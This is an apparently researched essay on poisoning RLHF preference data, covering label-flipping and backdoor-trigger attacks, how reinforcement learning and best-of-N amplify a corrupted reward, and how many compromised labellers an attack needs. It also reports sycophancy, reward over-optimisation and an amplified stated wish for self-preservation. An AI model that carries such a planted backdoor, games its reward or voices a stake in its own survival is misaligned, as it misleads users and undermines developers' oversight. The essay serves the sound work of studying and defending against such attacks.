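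Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, studied answer length, a feature present in nearly every pair. Longer answers cost more to generate, so an attacker might want to make a model wordier. They used a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs and an attack called RankPoison, which flips labels to favour the longer answer. It concentrates on pairs whose answers differ greatly in length and avoids those where a flip would most damage the reward model's judgement of safety.

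Before the attack, the reward model scored the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs. Flipping 5% of the labels with RankPoison raised this to 50.2%. A cruder version, which flipped random pairs in which the longer answer had lost, raised it to 46.1%. The flips shifted the labels five percentage points in favour of longer answers, so the cruder attack had roughly the expected effect and RankPoison had nearly twice that. After reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens, while the reward model's accuracy on safety fell by only one point. This would be useful to an attacker who wanted longer answers, but the effect is much weaker than the reversals that a rare trigger produced at the same poisoning rate.

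When Wang and colleagues used RankPoison to favour answers with exclamation marks instead, the effect on the finished model was far larger. The share of answers containing them rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. The unpoisoned model hardly used them, so honest labels probably contained little evidence for or against them. Reinforcement learning also contributed to this increase, so the figures don't directly measure the reward bonus.

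### An everyday word as the trigger

Wang and colleagues also showed that a common word can serve as the trigger. They again flipped the labels on 5% of all pairs, choosing only from questions beginning with "How", which made up less than a quarter of the prompts. RankPoison raised the reward model's preference for longer answers from 32.9% to 64.8% on "How" questions, but only from 43.6% to 44.3% on other prompts.

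A rough calculation reproduces much of this. If a fifth of the pairs begin with "How", flipping 5% of the whole dataset changes a quarter of those pairs. Each flip favours the longer answer, so the longer answer's share of wins should rise from about 33% to 58%. The crude version of the attack produced 58.6%, and RankPoison's choice of pairs added about six points.

Wang and colleagues assumed that this attacker had access to the whole dataset, which ordinary labellers lack, so every flip could go to a pair in which the longer answer had lost. If compromised labellers were assigned tasks at random, the longer answer would have won anyway in a third of their "How" comparisons. To gain the same 25 points, they would have to decide about 37% of all "How" comparisons. An everyday trigger can work, but a small group that cannot choose its tasks probably could not decide enough of the comparisons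 that contain it.

The common trigger also caused more visible damage. The reward model's accuracy at telling safe answers from harmful ones fell from 71% to 60% on "How" questions but stayed at about 70% on other prompts. An overall average would have hidden most of the fall, but a developer could have seen it by breaking the results down by question type. The finished model was less selective than the reward model. It gave longer answers than the unpoisoned model to 70% of "How" prompts and 54% of the others.

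### The cheapest set of flips

Each of these attacks succeeds with a certain number of flips, but fewer might be enough if they were better chosen. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, looked for the minimum. They begin with a simplified reward model that describes each answer by n fixed features and learns one weight per feature. The labels affect the fitted weights only through n totals, one for each feature. Each total is the chosen answer's value on that feature minus the rejected answer's value, summed over all pairs in the dataset.

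Two sets of flips that produce the same totals therefore produce the same reward model. If there are many more pairs than features, many sets will produce the totals the attacker wants, and the attacker can look for the smallest. A larger dataset gives the attacker more sets to choose from. Adding features rules some out, so it can't make the reward model easier to poison, provided the features stay fixed during training.

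Kusaka and colleagues moderately reduced the number of flipped labels on real data. They started with the 5% of labels flipped by RankPoison, searched for a smaller set, and trained language models on the results with DPO. They needed 20–30% fewer flips on Anthropic's full dataset of 160,800 pairs and 8–13% fewer on a set of about 74,000. They found no reduction on a set of 3,820 pairs, where some models had at least as many features as there were pairs. The attack with fewer flips was also weaker on Anthropic's data, lengthening one model's answers by 27% instead of 55%.

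The theory assumes an attacker who knows the whole dataset and how the reward model represents it, and who can adjust label probabilities freely. A group of contractors is unlikely to have all this knowledge and control. The result is more useful to a developer as a worst case, because a poisoning rate that looked safe against one published attack may not be safe against a more efficient version.

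### A fixed number or a fixed share?

Rando and Tramèr changed the poisoning rate but kept the dataset the same size, so the number and the share of corrupted pairs rose together. Their results can't show whether 212 pairs would still be enough in a dataset ten times as large, or whether the attacker would need 2,120.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned samples from that of their share of the data, though in stages of training other than reward modelling. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger, while 100 were not enough. The largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text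 as the smallest, and for the 13B model the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

They found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where they taught a model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

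Souly and colleagues did not test reward models or preference labels. They also point out that earlier studies of poisoning after pretraining, including Rando and Tramèr's, had not examined how the mix of clean and poisoned data affects the attack's success.

There is some reason to expect a similar result for reward models when the trigger is rare. Extra honest pairs without the trigger change neither the trigger share nor the number of corrupted labels, so in the simple calculation they don't change the bonus. With a common trigger, the share of labels corrupted should matter, because doubling a dataset would roughly double the honest comparisons for "How" questions, and the attacker would have to flip about twice as many labels to get the same effect.

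The comparison with fine-tuning has a weakness, though. Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of poisoned and clean harmful requests, with a refusal for each clean one, and enlarged the dataset only with harmless material that had little to do with the backdoor. If a developer made Anthropic's harmlessness data ten times larger, the reward model would train on ten times as many honest comparisons between harmful and harmless answers. None would contain the trigger, but they might strengthen the general preference for harmless answers that the attacker's labels have to overcome. How much this would matter depends on how well the reward model distinguishes triggered prompts from the rest.

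Rando and Tramèr infer that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples, but their evidence is one comparison from training the policy, not the reward model. Two passes of reinforcement learning with 3% of the data poisoned gave a weaker backdoor than one pass with 5%, although the two passes included slightly more poisoned prompts in total. However, the second pass repeated the same prompts, and repeated examples may have less effect than new ones.

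Even a fixed number of poisoned examples may not reliably predict whether an attack will succeed. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) held the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples constant and changed only which examples were poisoned. Across three fine-tuning settings with an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of triggered test prompts that produced the attacker's behaviour ranged from 3% to 80%. These results also come from fine-tuning, and selection made much less difference to Rando and Tramèr's reward models, but they are a reason to distrust any single threshold, including 212.

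No published experiment appears to have kept the same 212 corrupted pairs, added honest pairs until the dataset was ten or a hundred times as large, and measured a reward model's triggered accuracy at each size.

Whether a fixed number of pairs is enough, regardless of dataset size, would matter most for projects with many labellers. If 212 pairs were always enough, one person could supply them even in a set of a million pairs, instead of the 17 people in the earlier table. With few labellers, the difference largely disappears. Wu and colleagues note that only 70 people labelled the public dataset of about 330,000 pairs that RankPoison used, so four of them could corrupt nearly 6% of it. If the pairs were split evenly, each person would label about 4,700. One labeller could then corrupt 212 pairs, or the 1,650 that make up 0.5% of the set, and still label most of their pairs honestly.

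## How does training against a corrupted reward amplify the behaviour?

Users never see the reward model, so corrupting it does harm only through the policy trained against it. That training can turn a small difference in reward into a large difference in behaviour. The size of the behavioural difference depends on the reward bonus, on β, and on how often the policy showed the behaviour before training.

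### From a reward bonus to a change in behaviour

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives in a few steps. For each prompt, the policy should maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of ln(π / π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of a single ratio, π / (π_ref · exp(r/β)). The bottom half of that ratio becomes a proper probability distribution if we divide it by its total over all answers, Z:

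π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z. The policy does not affect Z, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that answers with the attacker's behaviour are otherwise as good as the rest, and that the reward model gives them a bonus D. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out of the odds, meaning the probability of the behaviour divided by the probability of its absence:

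new odds = old odds × exp(D/β)

With β = 0.25 and a reference policy that shows the behaviour in 1% of its answers, a bonus of 0.10 multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(0.4), or about 1.5, and raises its rate to about 1.5%. A bonus of 1.10 multiplies the odds by exp(4.4), or about 81, and raises the rate to about 45%. In the earlier calculation, a group earned these bonuses by deciding 5% and 50%, respectively, of the comparisons involving the trigger. The table adds a share of 95% and two other values of β.

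| Trigger share, s | Reward bonus, D | Final rate with β = 1 | Final rate with β = 0.25 | Final rate with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 1.1% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 1.10 | 2.9% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 3.66 | 28% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

When the honest labellers are indifferent, exp(D) is simply the ratio of votes for the trigger to votes against it, and the best policy raises this ratio to the power 1/β. At a trigger share of 50%, the trigger wins three comparisons for each one it loses. With β at 1 the odds triple, and with β at 0.25 they grow by 3⁴, or 81. A low β exaggerates whatever majority the labels contain, whether or not it is honest. (The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

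The KL penalty is a weak defence against a narrow behaviour. A policy can go from showing the behaviour in 1% of answers to showing it in all of them with a KL divergence of only ln 100, or 4.6, if it otherwise writes as before. At β = 0.25, the penalty for this is 1.15, and a reward bonus of that size is enough to produce the behaviour in half of all answers. If 2% of the training prompts contain the trigger, the average divergence over all prompts rises by less than 0.1, which would be hard to notice in a training log.

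The formula describes the policy after optimisation has finished, but real training stops after a limited number of steps. Some developers also use a β so small that, by the formula, almost any bonus would make the behaviour nearly certain. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), for example, uses 0.0001. With a β that small, the length of training and the answers the policy happens to write matter more than the penalty. Because the formula multiplies the starting odds, a behaviour that starts with zero probability stays at zero however large the bonus.

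Answers that show the behaviour may also be better or worse in other respects. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it have a higher average of exp(r/β) than the answers that don't. This average gives great weight to the highest rewards, so a few very high-scoring answers can make a behaviour more common even if its typical reward is below average. Under weak optimisation, the result depends only on the ordinary average reward.

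Shapira and colleagues tested the simpler version on reward models that nobody had attacked. They took questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. Selecting the highest-scoring answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

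### Choosing the best of 32

Best-of-N training can amplify a behaviour just as strongly. Consider the extreme case in which the reward model always gives the top score to an answer with the attacker's behaviour. If the policy shows the behaviour with probability p, the best of N answers shows it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The policy trains on the winners, and this probability becomes the p of the next round. With N = 32 and a starting rate of one answer in ten thousand, three rounds are enough:

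| Round | Share of answers with the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 96% |

While the behaviour is rare, each round multiplies its frequency by almost 32. Three rounds have the same effect as a single choice from 32³ = 32,768 answers. Yet each round changes the policy only modestly as measured by KL divergence, the usual measure. The divergence is about 2.5 for N = 32, using the formula ln N − (N − 1)/N, which *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) analyses.

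*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) connects repeated selection to the exponential formula. In its model, people choose among K answers with probabilities that follow the Bradley-Terry rule, and the developer retrains on those they choose. One round can raise an answer's probability at most K-fold. If K is very large, t rounds lead to the same policy as the KL-penalised objective with β = 1/t, so four rounds correspond to the β of 0.25 used above.

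Real reward models select the behaviour less reliably because they also reward quality, so a poor answer with the bonus can lose to a good one without it. With N = 32, an answer also has to beat 31 others, which is much harder than beating one. Suppose the reward model prefers the attacker's kind of answer in 83% of pairs. If such an answer always outscores exactly 83% of ordinary answers, it beats 31 random ones only 0.3% of the time (0.83³¹). If it outscores every ordinary answer on 83% of prompts and none on the rest, it wins 83% of the time. A rare behaviour spreads only if its chance of winning is above 1 in 32, the rate under random selection. A reward model that looks badly corrupted in pairwise tests may therefore still fail to spread the behaviour.

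### Six targets, two sentiments and three rounds

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) measured this growth round by round in *Best-of-Venom*. They wanted a model to mention a chosen target, either favourably or unfavourably, whatever the user asked. The six targets were Antifa, Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell. The two datasets were about 44,000 pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which has 349,000 pairs derived from Reddit votes. This gave 24 combinations of target, sentiment and dataset.

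The attacker added 2,000 new pairs to the Anthropic data (4.6%) and 3,500 to SHP (1%) instead of flipping labels. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned answers by inserting a mention of the target into good existing ones. The attacker also added poisoned answers to the supervised fine-tuning data, where they made up 2.3% of the Anthropic examples and 5.1% of the SHP examples. Labellers who only choose between answers could not do this, but labellers who write or edit answers could come closer if the developer reuses their text for fine-tuning.

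The reward model was a 3-billion-parameter version of FLAN-T5, an open Google model. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested how often it preferred a poisoned answer to the answer that people had originally preferred:

| Dataset | Sentiment | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| Anthropic | Negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP | Positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
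| SHP | Negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

The change is smaller on SHP because even the clean reward model scored PaLM 2's rewritten answers higher than the Reddit originals. Accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 72% on both datasets. The bonus partly extended to similar names. When Baumgärtner and colleagues replaced each target with a close relative, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, the poisoned reward models still scored the altered answers higher 64% of the time on the Anthropic data and 75% on SHP.

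They then trained an 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5 policy through three rounds of best-of-32. They counted an attack as successful if mentions with the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10% of test prompts. Eighteen of the 24 combinations met this standard. The table shows eight of the 24 combinations, including three of the six failures.

| Dataset | Target and sentiment | Reward model prefers poisoned answer | After fine-tuning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
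|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Coca-Cola, positive | 97.0% | 7.9% | 55.5% | 97.4% | 99.9% |
| Anthropic | Refugees, positive | 95.4% | 3.1% | 20.2% | 78.6% | 99.7% |
| Anthropic | Antifa, negative | 82.8% | 1.9% | 8.5% | 26.6% | 55.7% |
| Anthropic | Shell, negative | 86.7% | 1.5% | 5.1% | 18.5% | 52.2% |
| Anthropic | Refugees, negative | 72.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| SHP | Pfizer, positive | 94.6% | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
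| SHP | Coca-Cola, positive | 94.0% | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| SHP | Shell, negative | 91.6% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

These rates count only the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest, so a user who gets a single answer without this selection might see the behaviour less often.

Positive attacks worked much better than negative ones. Eleven of the 12 succeeded, and on the Anthropic data all six targets passed 99% by the third round. Baumgärtner and colleagues report that four of the six reached 95% on SHP, although the fourth, Shell, did so only when neutral and negative mentions were also counted. Only seven of the 12 negative attacks succeeded, and the strongest reached 75%. The negative attacks usually started from a lower rate, and on the Anthropic data their reward models were also weaker.

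Growth was much slower than ideal best-of-32 selection would produce. Positive mentions of refugees rose from 3.1% to 20% in one round, whereas perfect selection would have brought them to 63%. The exponential formula fits some of the slower cases well. For negative mentions of Antifa and Shell on the Anthropic data, the odds grew by a factor of 3.5 to 4.8 in every round, close to the constant factor that a fixed reward bonus would produce.

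Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest two thresholds. The first concerns how often the reward model preferred the poisoned answers. Of the 20 attacks where it did so at least 82.8% of the time, 17 succeeded, while only one attack below that level did. The second concerns how often the fine-tuned model mentioned the target in the way the attackers wanted before it was trained against the reward model. All 12 attacks that started above 5.3% succeeded, as did six of the 12 that started at or below it, including one that ended above 99%. The experiments covered only 24 combinations and one family of models, so both thresholds are better read as a summary of these results than as safe limits for other systems.

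The fine-tuning data also helped set those starting rates, so the experiment does not show what poisoned preference pairs could do alone. The corrupted reward still mattered a great deal. When a clean reward model chose among the same poisoned policy's answers, it rarely picked one that mentioned the target until most of them did. This is why Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend getting fine-tuning data and preference data from separate sources. The attack was also easy to notice when it succeeded, because the most heavily poisoned models mentioned their target on almost every prompt, relevant or not.

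### When the flaw is accidental

Reward over-optimisation, in which the policy finds odd answers that score better than they deserve, happens even without an attacker. Researchers usually study this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains on the smaller model's scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) credits this design to Gao and colleagues. The smaller model's scores almost always keep improving, but the gold scores may not. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200.

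Accidental flaws tend to lie among unusual answers that the reward model never saw in training. A policy has to change a lot before it reaches them, so stopping early avoids much of the damage. A planted bonus applies to answers like those in the training data and takes effect as soon as training begins. In 16 of Baumgärtner and colleagues' 24 combinations, mentions at least doubled in the first round. Larger reward models are also less prone to over-optimisation, but Rando and Tramèr found their larger reward model about as easy to corrupt as the smaller one.

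Some accidental reward flaws look much more like a planted bonus. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

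The Nerdy instructions worked rather like a trigger, but the behaviour also spread to responses without them. The reward applied only when the instructions were present, yet as creature words became more common in training with the instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. A planted backdoor might leak in the same way, which would make it easier to notice. It also helped the investigators that goblins were an odd thing to mention. Users and staff might have been slower to complain about mentions of a well-known brand.

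### When the model's own answers create the bias

Amplification doesn't require dishonest labels either. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) describe a model that biases its own preference data because its better answers share an irrelevant feature. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, so that when a prompt contained "can you", about half its answers were helpful and mentioned "AI" repeatedly, while the rest were poor and didn't mention it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each prompt by quality, and the best and worst formed a preference pair.

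In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen answer contained the word "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Twenty human labellers produced a similar imbalance, 36% to 1%. Yet when Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 matched answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", it preferred the version without the word 79% of the time. The reward model still learned to favour the word. In its own test on matched answers, it gave the version with "AI" a higher reward 77% of the time, by an average of 0.61.

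PPO and DPO both raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Best-of-N raised it from 20% to 60% at N = 16, where always picking an answer containing "AI" when one was available would have raised it to 97%. Best-of-N also amplified nine other biases, including praise for Tesla, sexist claims and a stated wish for self-preservation. When Hahm and colleagues made answers with and without the bias about equally good, the bias stopped growing. A slight difference in quality tripled the rate, from 11% to 33%.

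Here, as with compromised labellers, the reward model learns that answers with a certain feature tend to win. But if the labels are honest, checking the labellers will find nothing wrong. Replacing the reward model did not help either. When four outside reward models compared matched answers, they preferred those without the word "AI", yet using these models to select answers still made the word more common, because the policy's better answers contained it.

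In two further tests, Hahm and colleagues separated the effect of the data from that of the policy. They first trained reward models on the biased pairs and used them to train ordinary policies, in which the word "AI" had no link to answer quality. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other. Because β was only 0.001 in their PPO training, the exponential formula would predict "AI" in nearly every answer, but they measured these policies at the point where answer quality peaked. They also mixed biased pairs into Anthropic's original data. When these pairs made up 5% of the dataset, the larger of the two shares they tried, the word spread about as much as with the fully biased set.

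*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that poisoned only the supervised fine-tuning and left the reward and the reinforcement-learning data untouched. The fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to call an outside tool that an attacker controls. The attacker can make the tool return correct answers, so calling it earns more reward than the model's own attempts. After fine-tuning, the models called the tool at most 0.2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, they called it 40–98% of the time on inputs like those in training and 13–30% of the time on held-out ones. The attack did not involve preference labels, but it shows how quickly a behaviour can grow from almost nothing once it earns more reward. A compromised labeller would give a behaviour that advantage by corrupting the reward.

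### Collecting labels again

Many developers collect labels in several rounds, as Bai and colleagues did at Anthropic. In each round, labellers compare answers from the latest policy, and the developer retrains the reward model on those comparisons and then optimises the policy again. The new labels can correct a corrupted reward or reinforce it, depending on who decides the relevant comparisons.

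The group that decided 190 of 200 comparisons involving a brand name earned the brand a bonus of 3.66. If training then raises the brand to half of all answers, about 21,250 pairs in a new set of 42,500 will have exactly one answer that mentions it. A group that does 1% of the new labelling on randomly assigned tasks will decide about 212 of these pairs, and honest labellers who are indifferent to the brand will decide the rest. Over both sets together, the group's trigger share falls from 95% to under 2%, and the bonus falls to 0.04. With β at 0.25, a policy that starts again from the original 1% would then mention the brand in about 1.2% of its answers.

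This correction does not work when the backdoor is triggered by a secret word in the prompt, because the group still decides every comparison that contains the word. If the policy has learned the backdoor, it also gives harmful answers more readily in those conversations, so the group has more pairs in which it can prefer a harmful answer.

The correction also weakens if the behaviour becomes too common, because a label carries no information about a feature that both answers share. Hahm and colleagues ran five rounds with honest labels. In each round, they added pairs from the best policy so far and restarted training from the initial model. The best policy used "AI" in nearly every answer, so most new pairs had the word on both sides. The second and third rounds amplified the behaviour as fast as the first. By the fifth, the uninformative pairs had diluted the biased ones enough to suppress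 most of the growth, but answer quality also improved more slowly.

The policy that each round starts from also affects over-optimisation. Wolf and colleagues compared several ways of running four rounds of RLHF, with a gold reward model supplying honest labels. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared. The most reliable method kept all the old labels and restarted the policy from the fine-tuned model each time. Policies that continued from the previous round often could not recover from early over-optimisation, even with a better reward model. Keeping old labels also keeps any poisoned ones, so a developer who suspects an attack has to decide whether to keep them. The experiments did not test this choice because all their labels were honest.

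Even a small bonus can have a large effect if the developer starts each round of training from the latest policy and also measures the KL penalty from that policy, because each round multiplies the behaviour's odds again. With a bonus of 0.10 and β at 0.25, one full optimisation raises a behaviour from 1% to only 1.5%, but ten in a row would bring it to about 36%.

In some systems, users pick their favourite among several outputs and the next model trains directly on the picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies this loop when some users are malicious. Wei and Zhang prove that the model keeps improving by honest users' standards if the malicious users' preferences are positively correlated with honest ones. If the correlation is negative, the guarantee disappears, and mixing in real data is not enough to restore it.

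A planted bias can grow even in the favourable case. Suppose 2% of users always pick the best answer that mentions a certain brand, while everyone else ignores the brand. If each user sees enough answers that at least one almost always mentions the brand, the share of answers mentioning it grows from 1% to 3% after one round and 19% after ten. The answers may get better by honest standards throughout, so an overall quality score would not reveal the bias.

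A bias can persist after its source is removed if a model's outputs are reused as training data. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that had encouraged mentions of goblins, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, and it mentioned them more often than its predecessor even though it never launched with the personality. A developer who dismisses a group of compromised labellers would also have to check any training data written by models that learned from their choices.

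## Why does the backdoor often fail to reach the finished model?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes. The reward model scores the answers that the policy writes, so a bonus for the attacker's behaviour has no effect until one of those answers shows it. The compromised labellers cannot supply the behaviour themselves, because the reward model has replaced them at this stage.

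### Behaviour the policy never tries

In an earlier example, a reward bonus multiplied the odds of a behaviour by 81 and raised its rate from 1% to 45%. With the same bonus, a behaviour that starts at one in a million reaches only 81 in a million, or 0.008%, even with complete optimisation. In practice, the policy must also produce the behaviour at least once during training before the bonus can reinforce it. If training includes 2,125 triggered prompts and the policy answers each once, the chance that the behaviour appears at all is about 0.2%.

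The table repeats the calculation for other starting rates. The last two columns give how many times the policy would be expected to show the behaviour if it answered each triggered prompt once and stayed at its starting rate. The two prompt counts match poisoning rates of 0.5% and 5% in Rando and Tramèr's data.

| Starting rate | Rate after an 81-fold rise in odds | Expected occurrences in 212 triggered prompts | Expected occurrences in 2,125 triggered prompts |
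|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.008% | 0.0002 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 1% | 45% | 2 | 21 |
| 10% | 90% | 21 | 213 |

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the starting rate matters. The researchers rewarded several models only for producing one particular film quotation. A model that started out producing it in 3.5% of its answers made no visible progress for 40 training steps, then climbed to 99.9%. A model that started at 0.5% reached 10%, one that started at 0.3% reached 0.7%, and one that started at zero stayed there. The models also differed in other ways, but when the researchers first fine-tuned the two weak starters to produce the quotation 14% and 8% of the time, the same training brought them to 99% and 93%.

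*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) gives theoretical support for this. It shows that when only the final outcome is rewarded, any training method may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward queries to improve significantly on its starting model.

The obstacle shrinks if near misses also earn something. When Clay and colleagues scored answers by how closely they resembled the quotation, the model that had started at 0.5% reached almost 50%. On a competition mathematics problem, partial credit for correct intermediate steps took a model from 4% to 92%, while all-or-nothing scoring left it at 10%. (A start of about 4% was therefore enough for the quotation and too little for the mathematics, so there is no universal threshold.)

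A learned reward model scores every answer, including those that only partly show the behaviour the attacker wants. In principle, a corrupted reward model could lead the policy towards that behaviour in small steps, for example from firm refusals to hesitant ones and then to compliance. This works only if the reward model scores each step higher than the last, and a few hundred corrupted choices between existing answers don't guarantee that.

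### Ten times as much poison

Rando and Tramèr reversed most of a reward model's rankings with 212 corrupted pairs. They then used PPO to train 7B and 13B policies against 7B reward models poisoned at different rates. To test a policy, they collected its answers to 224 test-set prompts with and without the trigger, and scored them with a reward model trained on clean data. They removed the trigger before scoring, so any difference in score had to come from the answers.

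The backdoor emerged at a poisoning rate of 5% in policies of both sizes and grew stronger at 10%. The average score on untriggered prompts held steady, so a developer who tested only those prompts would have noticed little. The one warning sign was in the sample answers that Rando and Tramèr print, where the policies trained at 10% reply to several untriggered prompts with only an ellipsis.

Raising the poisoning rate made the reward model favour harmful answers more strongly, but it also put more triggered prompts into PPO, because both stages used the same prompts. In a further experiment with 3% of the data poisoned, one pass of PPO did not produce the backdoor but two passes did. The second pass trained the policy further without changing the reward model, so too little PPO training must have been at least part of the reason the backdoor failed after one pass.

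The untriggered prompts probably hinder the attacker too. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, there are 199 of them for every triggered one, and on those the reward model favours harmless answers. Until the policy learns to respond differently to prompts with the trigger, this training makes harmless answers more likely on those prompts as well. Harmful answers then become rarer before the corrupted reward has reinforced them much.

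Poisoning only conversations about murder also worked at a rate of 3%, but the backdoor had limited effect on other harmful topics. The reward model had reversed its rankings on those topics too, so the policy learned only the part of the flaw that it encountered in training. To test whether training for harmlessness alone had taught the policy to refuse every request, Rando and Tramèr added the helpfulness data at the same poisoning rate, but the backdoor generalised no better.

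All of this assumes that reward modelling and PPO use the same prompts, as they did at Anthropic in 2022. If a developer trains the policy on other prompts, a secret word may never appear during reinforcement learning, in which case the policy cannot learn the behaviour the word is meant to trigger.

Rando and Tramèr also tried supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data without reinforcement learning. Even at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, the trigger did not unlock harmful answers on unseen prompts and topics, and they concluded that PPO made the backdoor generalise. However, the policies in their PPO experiments had also been fine-tuned on poisoned data first. They report that the attack works when the fine-tuning data is clean, but give no separate figures for this.

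### Poisoning one stage or both

Experiments published in June 2026 did separate the stages. The researchers used Llama-3 8B and Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their fine-tuning set had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the model to refuse harmful requests. To poison one of these refusal examples, they added a trigger phrase to the request and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. For the later stages, they used the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data and, like Rando and Tramèr, added the trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels. They then tested the finished model on 250 harmful requests containing the trigger and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of those requests it complied with.

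Fine-tuning alone planted a strong backdoor. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 examples, produced a success rate above 90%, while the models still refused almost every untriggered request. PPO then changed the picture:

| Fine-tuning data | Reward model's training data | Backdoor after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% poisoned | Almost none |
| 2% of refusals poisoned | Clean | Almost none at any model size |
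| 2% of refusals poisoned | 5% poisoned | Strong in the larger models, absent in the 1.7B model |

The sampling obstacle may explain this. A model that has learned from 4,500 refusals rarely complies with a harmful request, so a corrupted reward model has few compliant responses to reward. If the fine-tuning data is also poisoned, the model often complies when the trigger appears, and the corrupted reward only has to preserve that behaviour. If only the fine-tuning data is poisoned, the clean reward model scores compliance below refusal, and PPO removes it.

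In Llama-3 8B, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals in the fine-tuning data, about 22 examples, was enough to make triggered answers clearly more harmful when 5% of the preference pairs were also poisoned. The 1.7B model showed no effect even when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned.

The evidence that reward-model poisoning fails alone is clearest for Llama-3 8B. A clean reward model gave its triggered answers lower scores than its untriggered ones only when both stages were poisoned. (The researchers label a similar chart of success rates as showing the 1.7B model, but the combined attack largely succeeds in that chart, and elsewhere they report that the 1.7B model resisted it. The label is probably a mistake.)

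The researchers' success rate is also a crude measure, because it counts a bare offer to help with a harmful request as compliance. They therefore compared reward scores too. Poisoning more of the fine-tuning data made the triggered answers more harmful, even where the success rates were similar.

The two poisoned stages may need to share a trigger. One test simulated two independent attackers who used different trigger phrases, one poisoning 1% of the refusals and the other 3% of the preference pairs. After PPO, the first phrase had no measurable effect and the second had almost none. The poisoning rates were lower than in the main experiments, which may explain part of the failure, but independent attackers are probably less dangerous than one group that reaches both stages.

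### When does clean training remove a backdoor?

Souly and colleagues also found that clean training can suppress a backdoor. They fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on simulated alignment data. Between 50 and 100 examples made the backdoor much less effective but did not quite eliminate it, and in a 6.9-billion-parameter model its success rate fell almost to zero.

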